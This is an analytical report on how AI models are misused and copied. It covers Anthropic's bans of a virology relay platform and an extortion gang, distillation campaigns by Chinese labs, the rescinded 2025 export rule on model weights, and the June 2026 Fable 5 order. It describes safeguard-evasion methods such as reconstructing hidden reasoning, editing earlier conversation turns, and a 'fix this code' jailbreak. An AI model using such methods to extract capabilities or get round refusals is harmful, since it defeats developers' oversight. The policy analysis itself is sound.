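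Old records also let a company search for things it didn't know to look for at the time. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped a weapons programme. The company concluded that it can't safely offer advanced biological abilities without account checks and at least basic data retention. Similar reasoning is presumably why it required 30 days of retention with Fable 5.

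Customers have good reasons to object to providers keeping their requests. A hospital's requests may contain patient records, and a programmer's may contain passwords. The longer a provider keeps them, the more there is for an intruder to steal. Keeping requests for thirty days seems a reasonable compromise for the strongest models, though it would not cover a group that spreads its misuse over a year.

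### A virology platform and an extortion gang

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months, spread more easily and evade the immune system. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a zero-retention service to hide the traffic's content. When Claude refused a request, the platform could pass it to a competitor's model.

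Anthropic stopped the original request immediately and banned the accounts that month. It worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other affected AI companies. But the operator was back within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its users still reached Claude through partners with zero retention. Claude also did some editing for the chikungunya project, whose materials now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

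The other case involves affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Anthropic describes an intrusion in which the attackers used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted stolen data on a public website to press for a ransom.

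The affiliates also stole API keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic eventually banned accounts linked to the group and worked with the authorities and victims. Enforcement that takes weeks can't prevent a three-hour break-in, but it can stop a campaign before it reaches more victims.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a suspected state-sponsored group that used Claude to attack about 30 targets, with the model doing much of the work autonomously. By September 2026 Anthropic was finding the same method among every type of attacker it investigated. One Russian-speaking criminal operation attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed. Free software for running such attacks now does much of what the 2025 group had to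 set up for itself.

### The same operations with a stolen copy

If the virology platform had run on a stolen copy of Claude, without the safeguards, none of Anthropic's enforcement would have happened. No request would have been blocked in May, so there would have been nothing to investigate. There would also have been no victim to report it, because planning an experiment doesn't involve breaking into anyone's computer. Outsiders might learn of the work from a published paper, a supplier or an informant. In the worst case they would learn of it from an outbreak, and even that might not reveal a deliberate release, because chikungunya already circulates naturally.

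The extortion gang would have left much more evidence. Its victims would still have the ransom demand and records of strange log-ins and bulk downloads, and police would investigate much as they did before criminals used AI. They would find it harder to connect the victims, though, because each organisation sees only its own intrusion, whereas Anthropic could see one stolen API key being used against several. The gang would also have less reason to steal API keys, so no customer would notice a strange bill for AI use. The victims' records would probably not show which model the attacker had used, if any.

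Investigators would have had to piece together the 2025 campaign from about 30 separate places. Some targets might never have noticed anything. A government could still connect the attacks if the group reused its servers or malware, but the group could make this harder. In 2026, Anthropic found Russian spies who had AI agents rewrite their malware whenever a security product detected it.

If a state keeps its copy secret, the usage policy continues to work for everyone else. But losing sight of that state matters more than losing sight of an ordinary customer, because many of the report's most serious cases involved states or people working for them. Anthropic saw a Chinese military researcher change the default scenario of a targeting program to 12 targets in Taiwan. It also saw the group in Yemen return to Claude within hours of a failed rocket test to work out what had gone wrong. People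 with their own copy could do such work without revealing it to an American company.

If criminals sold a stolen model, the people Anthropic had banned would be among the most eager buyers. Bans would still hinder those who couldn't find a seller or afford the chips. After a public leak, anyone with enough hardware could ignore the usage policy, and Anthropic's logs would increasingly cover only people who didn't mind being monitored or who found the hosted service more convenient.

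A consultant used Claude, without needing to steal it, to build Lakana 360, a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system analyses people's communications using models that run on its own machines. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the engineering, but acknowledged that the ban did not affect the system itself. If the intelligence service had held a stolen copy of Claude, it could have done the engineering privately too.

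### Copying a model through its answers

An API keeps the weights secret, but a competitor can train on the answers it returns. In distillation, a developer sends many tasks to a stronger "teacher" model and saves its answers. The developer then trains a "student" model on these tasks and answers, adjusting the student's weights to make it more likely to answer as the teacher did. The student gains some of the teacher's ability but has its own weights. Stanford's Alpaca, trained on answers from an OpenAI model, was a small-scale example.

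Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, said that the company itself uses distillation to improve its models (林, 2026, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*). Anthropic objects when competitors distil Claude without permission, which they usually do through fake accounts.

The model's reasoning, which it writes out before answering, is the most valuable thing to copy because it gives a model trained on it every step to imitate, while the answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number. Anthropic therefore returns a summary of the reasoning, along with a coded reference that its servers can use to look up the full version later. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved these references, started new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Alibaba more simply added an instruction to every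 request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer.

Anthropic can respond because it still runs the model. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the model's reasoning. Its opponents also keep experimenting. One lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

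### 151 million exchanges

Anthropic's reported counts of distillation exchanges have grown quickly. In February 2026 it said Chinese labs had made 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Lawfare noted. In June it told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) gives the period for that count as 22 April to 5 June. By September Anthropic had counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba operators between May and July. These last two periods overlap, so their counts can't be added together.

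The periods also differ between companies, so the table includes a daily average for each.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges counted | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

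DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half as high. Anthropic found that Z.ai used Claude mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected, so not every exchange taught a model something new. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. Some of those customers were handling sensitive material. One was working with data from a Russian defence agency, and live passwords ended up on Anthropic's servers.

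Anthropic has to look at many accounts together because a limit on requests per account can miss a large operation. Alibaba's operation peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is up to about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which is nothing like a person typing, so a per-account limit would have caught it. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account made about six requests a day, fewer than many ordinary users make, and the same limit would have missed them.

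### The September advisory and the replies

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies consider distillation the core of how these companies develop models. They also called DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

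Two days later Anthropic accused seven companies, five of which are on the agencies' list. The other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap makes the general charge more credible, though the two accounts aren't fully independent if the agencies relied on data from Anthropic.

The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are hard to reconcile. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before either American model existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use, so distilling it hardly counts as theft.

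The claim about Fable 5 also deserves some caution. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale. The advisory repeats that Moonshot used Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic, which is in the best position to know, says Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus. The only attempt on Fable it describes in detail was by Z.ai, which gave up.

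China's foreign ministry called the advisory "unfounded accusations and smears" and said the country's AI was the result of self-reliance. The ministry did not address any of the specific allegations, and no company was known to have rebutted them by 10 September (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). According to 林, Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's accusations, and DeepSeek had not replied to questions sent outside office hours. A company may have legal reasons to stay silent, so its silence is weak evidence of guilt.

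Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, had offered a fuller defence in June. Tian told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Tian is right that distillation is common, but that does not excuse stolen cards and thousands of false identities, which are the stronger part of Anthropic's complaint.

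The agencies recommend that American companies watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could make the distilled data much less useful, because the new model would be trained on flawed answers without its developer realising. It could also give worse answers, with no explanation, to an honest customer who is wrongly suspected. All three measures depend on the developer hosting the model, so none would affect a stolen copy.

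### What distillation and weight theft each yield

| | Distillation | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | part of what the model reveals in its answers | everything the model can do |
| Cost | access to the teacher, plus training a student | the break-in, plus chips to run the copy |
| Delay | weeks or months after the distiller gets access | as long as copying takes, possibly before release |
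| Visibility | up to millions of requests in the developer's records | possibly no trace |

A distiller can learn only from what the API returns. When Z.ai was preparing GLM-5.3, it tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, but Anthropic reports that the safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai then turned to another American company's leading model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Its staff chose these two models because they judged the safeguards on them to be weaker than Fable's. A thief with Fable's weights would not have needed another model. The episode also shows that one developer's precautions can fail if a rival's model is nearly as good and easier to distil.

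Kimi K3 is strong at front-end coding and weak at attacking browsers. This is roughly what one would expect if Moonshot distilled Fable, since Fable's classifiers pass hacking requests to an older model. But Moonshot may simply have spent less effort on hacking.

Blocking dangerous topics is only a partial defense against distillation. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. General reasoning is useful for almost everything. The student also doesn't inherit the safeguards around the teacher model. Kratsios warned in an April memo that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

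Distillation and weight theft may be closer in cost than one would expect. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges cost one cent, the total would be $1.5 million, and at ten cents it would be $15 million. Operators who use stolen cards or share subscriptions pay less. In the earlier example, a state operation to steal weights cost an average of $40 million per success. But a distiller also needs a capable model of its own to train, and the staff and chips to train it, which Alibaba has and an extortion gang does not. Distillation therefore mostly helps other AI developers catch up, whereas anyone who can rent a few servers can use stolen weights.

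A distiller also has to wait until it can get an account. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected partners. Limiting access to a few users protects well against distillation, which needs many requests, but it doesn't stop someone from copying the weights off a server. Distillation also leaves records that the developer can count. Anthropic's figures for Z.ai include 770,609 exchanges in ten days, but it might have no record of a successful theft of weights.

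Distillation weakens the case for spending heavily to guard weights, because others will be able to copy some of a model's abilities through its API anyway. But the abilities they can't copy this way include those that developers restrict most tightly. Because a model's answers can transfer some of its abilities abroad, access to a hosted model should arguably be treated as an export in itself.

### Do bans matter if users come back?

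A sceptic could say that theft would change little, because banned users already return under new accounts. The virology platform was back within days. Alibaba's operators quickly moved their traffic to a second set of accounts after Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 that they were using. One propagandist in Bangladesh went through 29 accounts.

A ban's effect depends on how long the user had access before it and how long they take to return. If Anthropic takes 20 days to ban an account and the user takes three days to open another, the user has access about 87 percent of the time. If Anthropic takes only two days, this falls to 40 percent, compared with 100 percent for someone with a stolen copy of the model. Faster detection can therefore make bans worthwhile even against people who always come back. It works less well against an organisation like Alibaba, which had spare accounts ready, although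 buying and replacing thousands of accounts still costs money.

Returning users also face the same safeguards each time. The bird flu researcher could reach Claude from a barred country but was still limited to weak models. The virology platform's developers had to send biology questions to other companies' models because Claude kept refusing them, and they wrote a test that failed if one of those questions reached Claude. With a stolen copy, they could have removed the refusals once and used the strongest model for everything.

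The sceptic is mostly right about determined groups that need only what an ordinary account provides. A state-backed team that wants help with routine programming can get it through a reseller, and stealing the weights would gain it little except privacy. But each time a banned group returns, the developer has another chance to learn about its activities. Anthropic learned about the platform's test, and learned that the chikungunya research had gone beyond a funding proposal, only because the operator and its users came back to Claude after the ban.

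## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: an export licence for model weights

On 15 January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration published a rule on which countries could hold the weights of models like Claude. The law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that the rule's controls on model weights would have been the first in US export law. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. No developer had to apply for a licence under it, but the text sets out in detail how such a licence would have worked.

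### Why the government singled out weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, set out the rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The bureau reasoned that a hostile government could do nothing with a model's code alone, and couldn't train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips, which the same rule restricted.

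The bureau worried about theft as well. Each data centre abroad that holds a copy of the weights gives thieves another target, even in an allied country with good export controls. The bureau thought a single theft could do extreme harm. A terrorist group with a copy would have the model's abilities permanently, and it would be hard to stop the copy from spreading.

Most governance proposals leave their assumption about secrecy unstated, but the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote it down. It assessed that the most advanced closed models were "closely held by their developers". In the same passage, it listed the people who can use such a model, including malicious actors who have stolen the weights, so it recognised that secrecy could fail. It responded by limiting where lawful copies could go, which makes theft less likely but doesn't govern copies already stolen.

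### Classification 4E091

American export law has a list of controlled items, each with a code. The rule added 4E091, which covers the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations, such as multiplications.

The rule explains how to count training operations. In a simple model with *N* weights, each piece of training data takes about 2*N* operations to produce an output and another 4*N* to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training on *D* pieces of data therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. A model with a trillion weights, all used for every token, would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The bureau used this count as a stand-in for ability and acknowledged that better measures might be developed.

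A developer couldn't stay under the threshold by training on the outputs of someone else's closed model. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by one such model, the developer also had to count the operations used to train that model. A company that distilled Claude on a large scale might therefore have made a controlled model even if its own training run was fairly small.

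The E in the code places weights in the list's "technology" group, which affects who counts as a foreign recipient. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and that the law excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Weights are a bit like object code, since nobody can read them, but the bureau called them technology, so showing them to a foreign researcher in California could count as a deemed export. The rule waived the licence for permanent employees of companies based in the United States or 18 listed allies, so a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American developer could work on the weights without one. This was sensible because American developers depend on foreign researchers, but it left companies to manage the risk of a disloyal employee.

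### Open models and the moving floor

The rule did not control "published" weights. The bureau thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because small research groups use them to study safety and build defences. It also knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. People could train a published model further without making it subject to the rule's controls, as long as the extra training stayed below 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher.

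A second exclusion let developers send the weights of some closed models anywhere without a licence under 4E091. It applied to closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. The bureau thought nobody would have a reason to divert a closed model when a better one was free to download.

The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. If the rule had survived, the government would have had to work out how much training it takes to match an open model like Kimi K3, and then release every closed model below that figure from control. This might have released fewer models than expected, because the exclusion was based on the number of training operations, not on ability. A closed model trained inefficiently, with a lot of computing power, could stay under control even if an open model was just as good.

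### Where weights could go

A developer needed a licence to send controlled weights to any other country, unless an exception applied. The location of the recipient's headquarters mattered most.

| Recipient's headquarters | Where the weights would be | What the rule required |
|---|---|---|
| United States or a listed ally | anywhere except Macau and the countries of concern | no licence, if the facility met the storage conditions |
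| United States or a listed ally | Macau or a country of concern, such as China | a licence |
| any other country | any foreign country | a licence, with denial presumed |

The bureau was not entirely consistent about how it would treat applications. One passage of the preamble applies a presumption of denial to every application, and another applies a presumption of approval to the listed allies. In the regulation itself, the presumption of denial covers only recipients based outside the list. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's summary, interprets the rule as approval for the allies and denial for everyone else, which seems the most natural reading.

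The rule also covered foreign models. If a developer trained a model abroad on chips subject to US export controls, as nearly all the best ones did, the weights were subject to those controls too. An Indian company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Mumbai would have needed a US export licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. The controls still applied if the model was later fine-tuned or compressed.

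The rule added no new restrictions on API access, so people in most of the world could keep using models whose weights their own companies could not hold.

### A lawful transfer

Suppose an American developer has a closed model with a trillion weights, trained on 50 trillion tokens. Training it took 3 × 10^26 operations by the bureau's formula, three times the threshold. The developer wants to put a copy in a data centre in Brazil to give customers there faster answers.

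The developer hasn't published the model, and we assume that no open model is nearly as powerful, so the exclusions don't apply. Whether it needs a licence then depends on who runs the data centre. Brazil is not a listed ally, but if the operator is an American cloud company, an exception lets the developer go ahead without a licence, provided that the building and its staff meet the storage conditions. If the operator is a Brazilian company, the developer has to apply for a licence and should expect a refusal.

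To meet the storage conditions, the operator had to comply with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that hold its unclassified data, and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. The server rooms could have no windows. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. The operator also had to vet staff and keep out anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a country of concern.

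The weights had to be kept on machines that no other organisation used. The operator had to work out the data rate that each connection to the weights needed, and cap it there. A connection fast enough to leak the whole model within six months could offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering questions. For a one-terabyte file, that threshold is about half a megabit per second, a twentieth of the 10-megabit cap, under which a theft would take nine days. At half a megabit per second, a thief who could compress the file to a quarter of its size would need about six weeks.

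### The same model, stolen

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the model from the developer's own servers in the United States. The weights are still controlled, and the thief needs a licence to send them abroad but would not apply for one. Officials would therefore never check the destination or the recipient's headquarters, or apply the presumption of denial, because these steps begin with a licence application.

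Only the storage conditions could have made a difference, but they didn't apply in this case. Developers had to meet them to export weights under the exception, but not to keep weights at home. If the spies had gone after the copy in Brazil, they would have faced the speed limits, guards and staff vetting, so the rule could have left the foreign copy better protected than the original.

The conditions never became binding, because the government dropped the rule eight months before companies had to meet them. The deadline was 15 January 2026, a year after the rule's publication.

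### What the rule could still do afterwards

The rule would still have had some uses after a theft. It required a licence to send weights out of the United States, to pass them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them between holders inside a foreign country. If a criminal group had sold a stolen model to ten buyers abroad, each sale would have been a further breach of American law.

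Buyers and helpers would also have been at risk. An older provision of export law, General Prohibition 10, bars people from buying, storing, using or servicing an item they know was exported illegally. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) records that on the day the bureau announced the rescission, it also issued guidance on how the prohibition applies to China's advanced chips.

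That guidance was easier to follow than a similar warning about weights would be. A company can identify a Huawei chip by its maker and model number, but a cloud company that rents out a server generally can't tell whether the file on it is a stolen model or a free one. The developer could send cloud companies a digital fingerprint of the stolen file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and a thief who trains away the model's refusals changes many of them.

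The rule's instructions to cloud companies wouldn't have done much to stop a thief from renting chips to run a stolen model. They warned companies to be careful when a foreign customer wanted to train a controlled model, but stated that renting out chips for inference, which is all a thief needs, was not prohibited.

Prosecutors could have added an export charge to the usual ones for hacking and stealing trade secrets, but they would have had to prove that the model took at least 10^26 operations to train. The stolen file shows how many weights the model has but not how much data it was trained on, so prosecutors would have needed the developer's records. They would also have needed a defendant they could arrest, which rules out most foreign spies.

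The rule would have done the least against a state secretly running a stolen copy on its own chips. It would have done somewhat more against a criminal market, by making buyers nervous. It would have worked best on large, law-abiding companies that knew about the theft, although most of them would refuse to use a stolen model anyway. Even this effect could have been temporary, because the controls would have stopped covering the stolen model once open models had raised the threshold above it.

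### Would leaked weights count as published?

If a thief had posted the weights for anyone to download, it isn't clear that the rule would still have applied to them. Export regulations exclude published technology, which means technology available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Harvard Law Review describes the exclusion as covering software that has spread widely, and connects it to First Amendment protections for free speech. Neither the regulations' definition nor the Review's description depends on who published the technology.

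The bureau's reasoning also supports treating a leaked model as published. The bureau declined to control models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because copies were already in data centres around the world, so controls "would be ineffective". Controls on a frontier model would be ineffective for the same reason a week after someone posts its weights.

On the other hand, a thief has no right to lift the owner's restrictions. The developer still claims the weights as a trade secret, so one could argue that they are not available "without restrictions", even if a website lets anyone download them. The storage guidelines also exempt "intentional publication", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of a developer's own decision. And if a leak counted as publication, a spy could steal a model, post it briefly on an obscure site, and claim that everyone was now free to use it.

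I think a court would probably have separated the thief from the public, though nobody ever had reason to ask one.

The upload would still have been an unlicensed export, because the weights were secret until then. Later downloaders could reasonably have argued that they were using published technology.

A leak could also have removed the licence requirement for models that nobody stole. Suppose the stolen model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, counted as published and was better than any open model. It would then have set the new floor, and a rival developer could have sent the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to any company in Brazil or India without a licence under 4E091.

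### Why the government withdrew it

The Trump administration said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and, as Steptoe reports, undermined diplomatic relations. These stated objections had little to do with theft. Much of the rule dealt with chips, including caps on how many each country could import. Its list of favoured allies left out friendly countries such as Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, whose governments might understandably have resented the rule.

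The objection about innovation seems weaker for weights than for chips. Developers of closed models rarely hand their weights to foreign companies, and the rule still let them sell access through an API. It would have mainly restricted organisations outside the listed countries that wanted to run a frontier model on their own machines, such as a Polish hospital with sensitive records. Refusing the weights to the hospital's supplier would have protected less if a criminal group already had a copy.

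Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the bureau promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule but gave no timetable for the replacement. When the government wanted to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had no classification for weights that it could use, according to Harvard Law Review, and the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter instead.

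### Encryption or centrifuges?

Export controls work fairly well on centrifuges, which are heavy and hard to make and can't be copied like a file, but they worked badly on encryption software. In 1991, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon turned up abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996.

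Encryption is still on the control list, and the diffusion rule reprints the entry. The entry covers products that use common encryption methods with keys longer than 56 bits, which now includes almost any phone or computer. Many paragraphs of the entry then exclude ordinary products, including, in one example, an exercise bike with a web browser.

Like encryption software, model weights can be copied perfectly and sent across a border in hours. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions by a single country are therefore unlikely to contain open models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, consider frontier models in general hard to control through export law.

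Frontier model weights are easier to control than encryption software was, at least while they are still on the developer's machines. The encryption program PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on a home computer. A one-terabyte model would fill about 700,000 floppy disks, and it needs a server full of data-centre chips to run at a useful speed. Programmers abroad could also write their own encryption software from published mathematics, but nobody can write a model's weights that way.

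Once a copy is out, though, the size of the file only delays the next copy by a few hours or days. The supply of chips still limits the holder, so the reply is a better argument for controlling chips than for licensing weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* goes further and proposes building checks into the chips to verify what they are running. In principle, this could detect a stolen model as well as an open one. But the chips already in use would have to be replaced or adapted, and the paper acknowledges that such checks raise civil liberties problems.

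Export controls on weights also don't need to last as long as those on encryption, which helps regulators. A good encryption program stays useful for decades, so controls on it had to hold for decades. A stolen frontier model stays ahead of freely available ones for perhaps three to ten months. Controls on weights only need to hold for that long, but they must be effective from the day training ends.

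## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5: an export control that acted as a recall

A year after the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it used export law against a finished AI model for the first time. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The export control in practice acted as a recall for 18 days.

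### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. It had told the government about the release several times beforehand and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

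Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The deadline passed, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

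Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked, even though it was the version with stronger safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 went to a list of institutions that officials could check.

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back.

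### The licence requirement

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence for a certain transaction, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. According to News Times (2026), he told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, including deemed exports, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

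The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that this worry had some basis, given the models' reported capabilities. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to every foreign national.

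The other ground is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick about it on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that the Act requires, and whether other models, including open ones, had the same abilities.

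### Is using a model an export?

A control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend legally. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling only the weights would not have affected ordinary users. In his letter, Lutnick instead treated access to the running model as the export.

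That is hard to reconcile with the department's earlier positions. In 2016 it explained that potential access to technology doesn't count as the "release" that a deemed export requires. Under its opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on ever since, using software in the cloud is not an export.

Commerce could argue that distillation turns access into a transfer. Harvard Law Review counters that people can also reverse-engineer object code with some effort, yet releasing it isn't a deemed export. That seems right about the law as written, but it is less reassuring about the risk, because Alibaba's operators were heavily distilling Claude that same summer.

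Rozenshtein raises another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Working attack code might qualify. But the letter covered the models whatever users asked, so Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian use Fable 5 even for harmless requests, such as recipes.

Congress was already working on this gap. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill would let Commerce control "remote access" if it determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) defines remote access as a foreign person using a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that existing controls did not cover such access. If he was right, the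 power Commerce used in June was one Congress had not yet given it.

This is good but not conclusive evidence against the order, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has. The sponsors were also thinking mainly about chips. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, estimates that remote rental could raise China's supply of computing power by at least 60 percent in 2026.

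The Senate's version is narrower. According to Congress Docket, it covers rented cloud infrastructure and users from countries of concern. It probably would not have supported the June order, because a finished model behind an API isn't rented infrastructure and the order also covered citizens of friendly countries. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that the Senate had still not voted at the end of July.

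The bill would probably help more against a stolen model through its effect on chips. Commerce could require a licence before a foreign customer rents servers to run the model, which would hinder a thief with no data centre. The House definition would not cover a state that runs a stolen copy in its own data centre, because that involves no remote access.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government withdrew the order a week later, before a court could settle the question.

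### "Fix this code"

The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, a White House adviser. As Rozenshtein relays it, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic showed that it could get past the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos's abilities. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or pull the model, and he refused. Sacks said that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the administration acted reluctantly. Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused access.

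In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the problem as narrow and the process as rushed. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known.

Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her description of the test. The researchers gave Fable 5 code that contained known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security issues, but wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code". To write a patch, the model has to find the flaw, and an attacker could use that information too. Moussouris argued that nobody could really correct this behaviour without making the model worse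 for defenders, who need this kind of help.

Anthropic later tested how unusual the results were. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest models.

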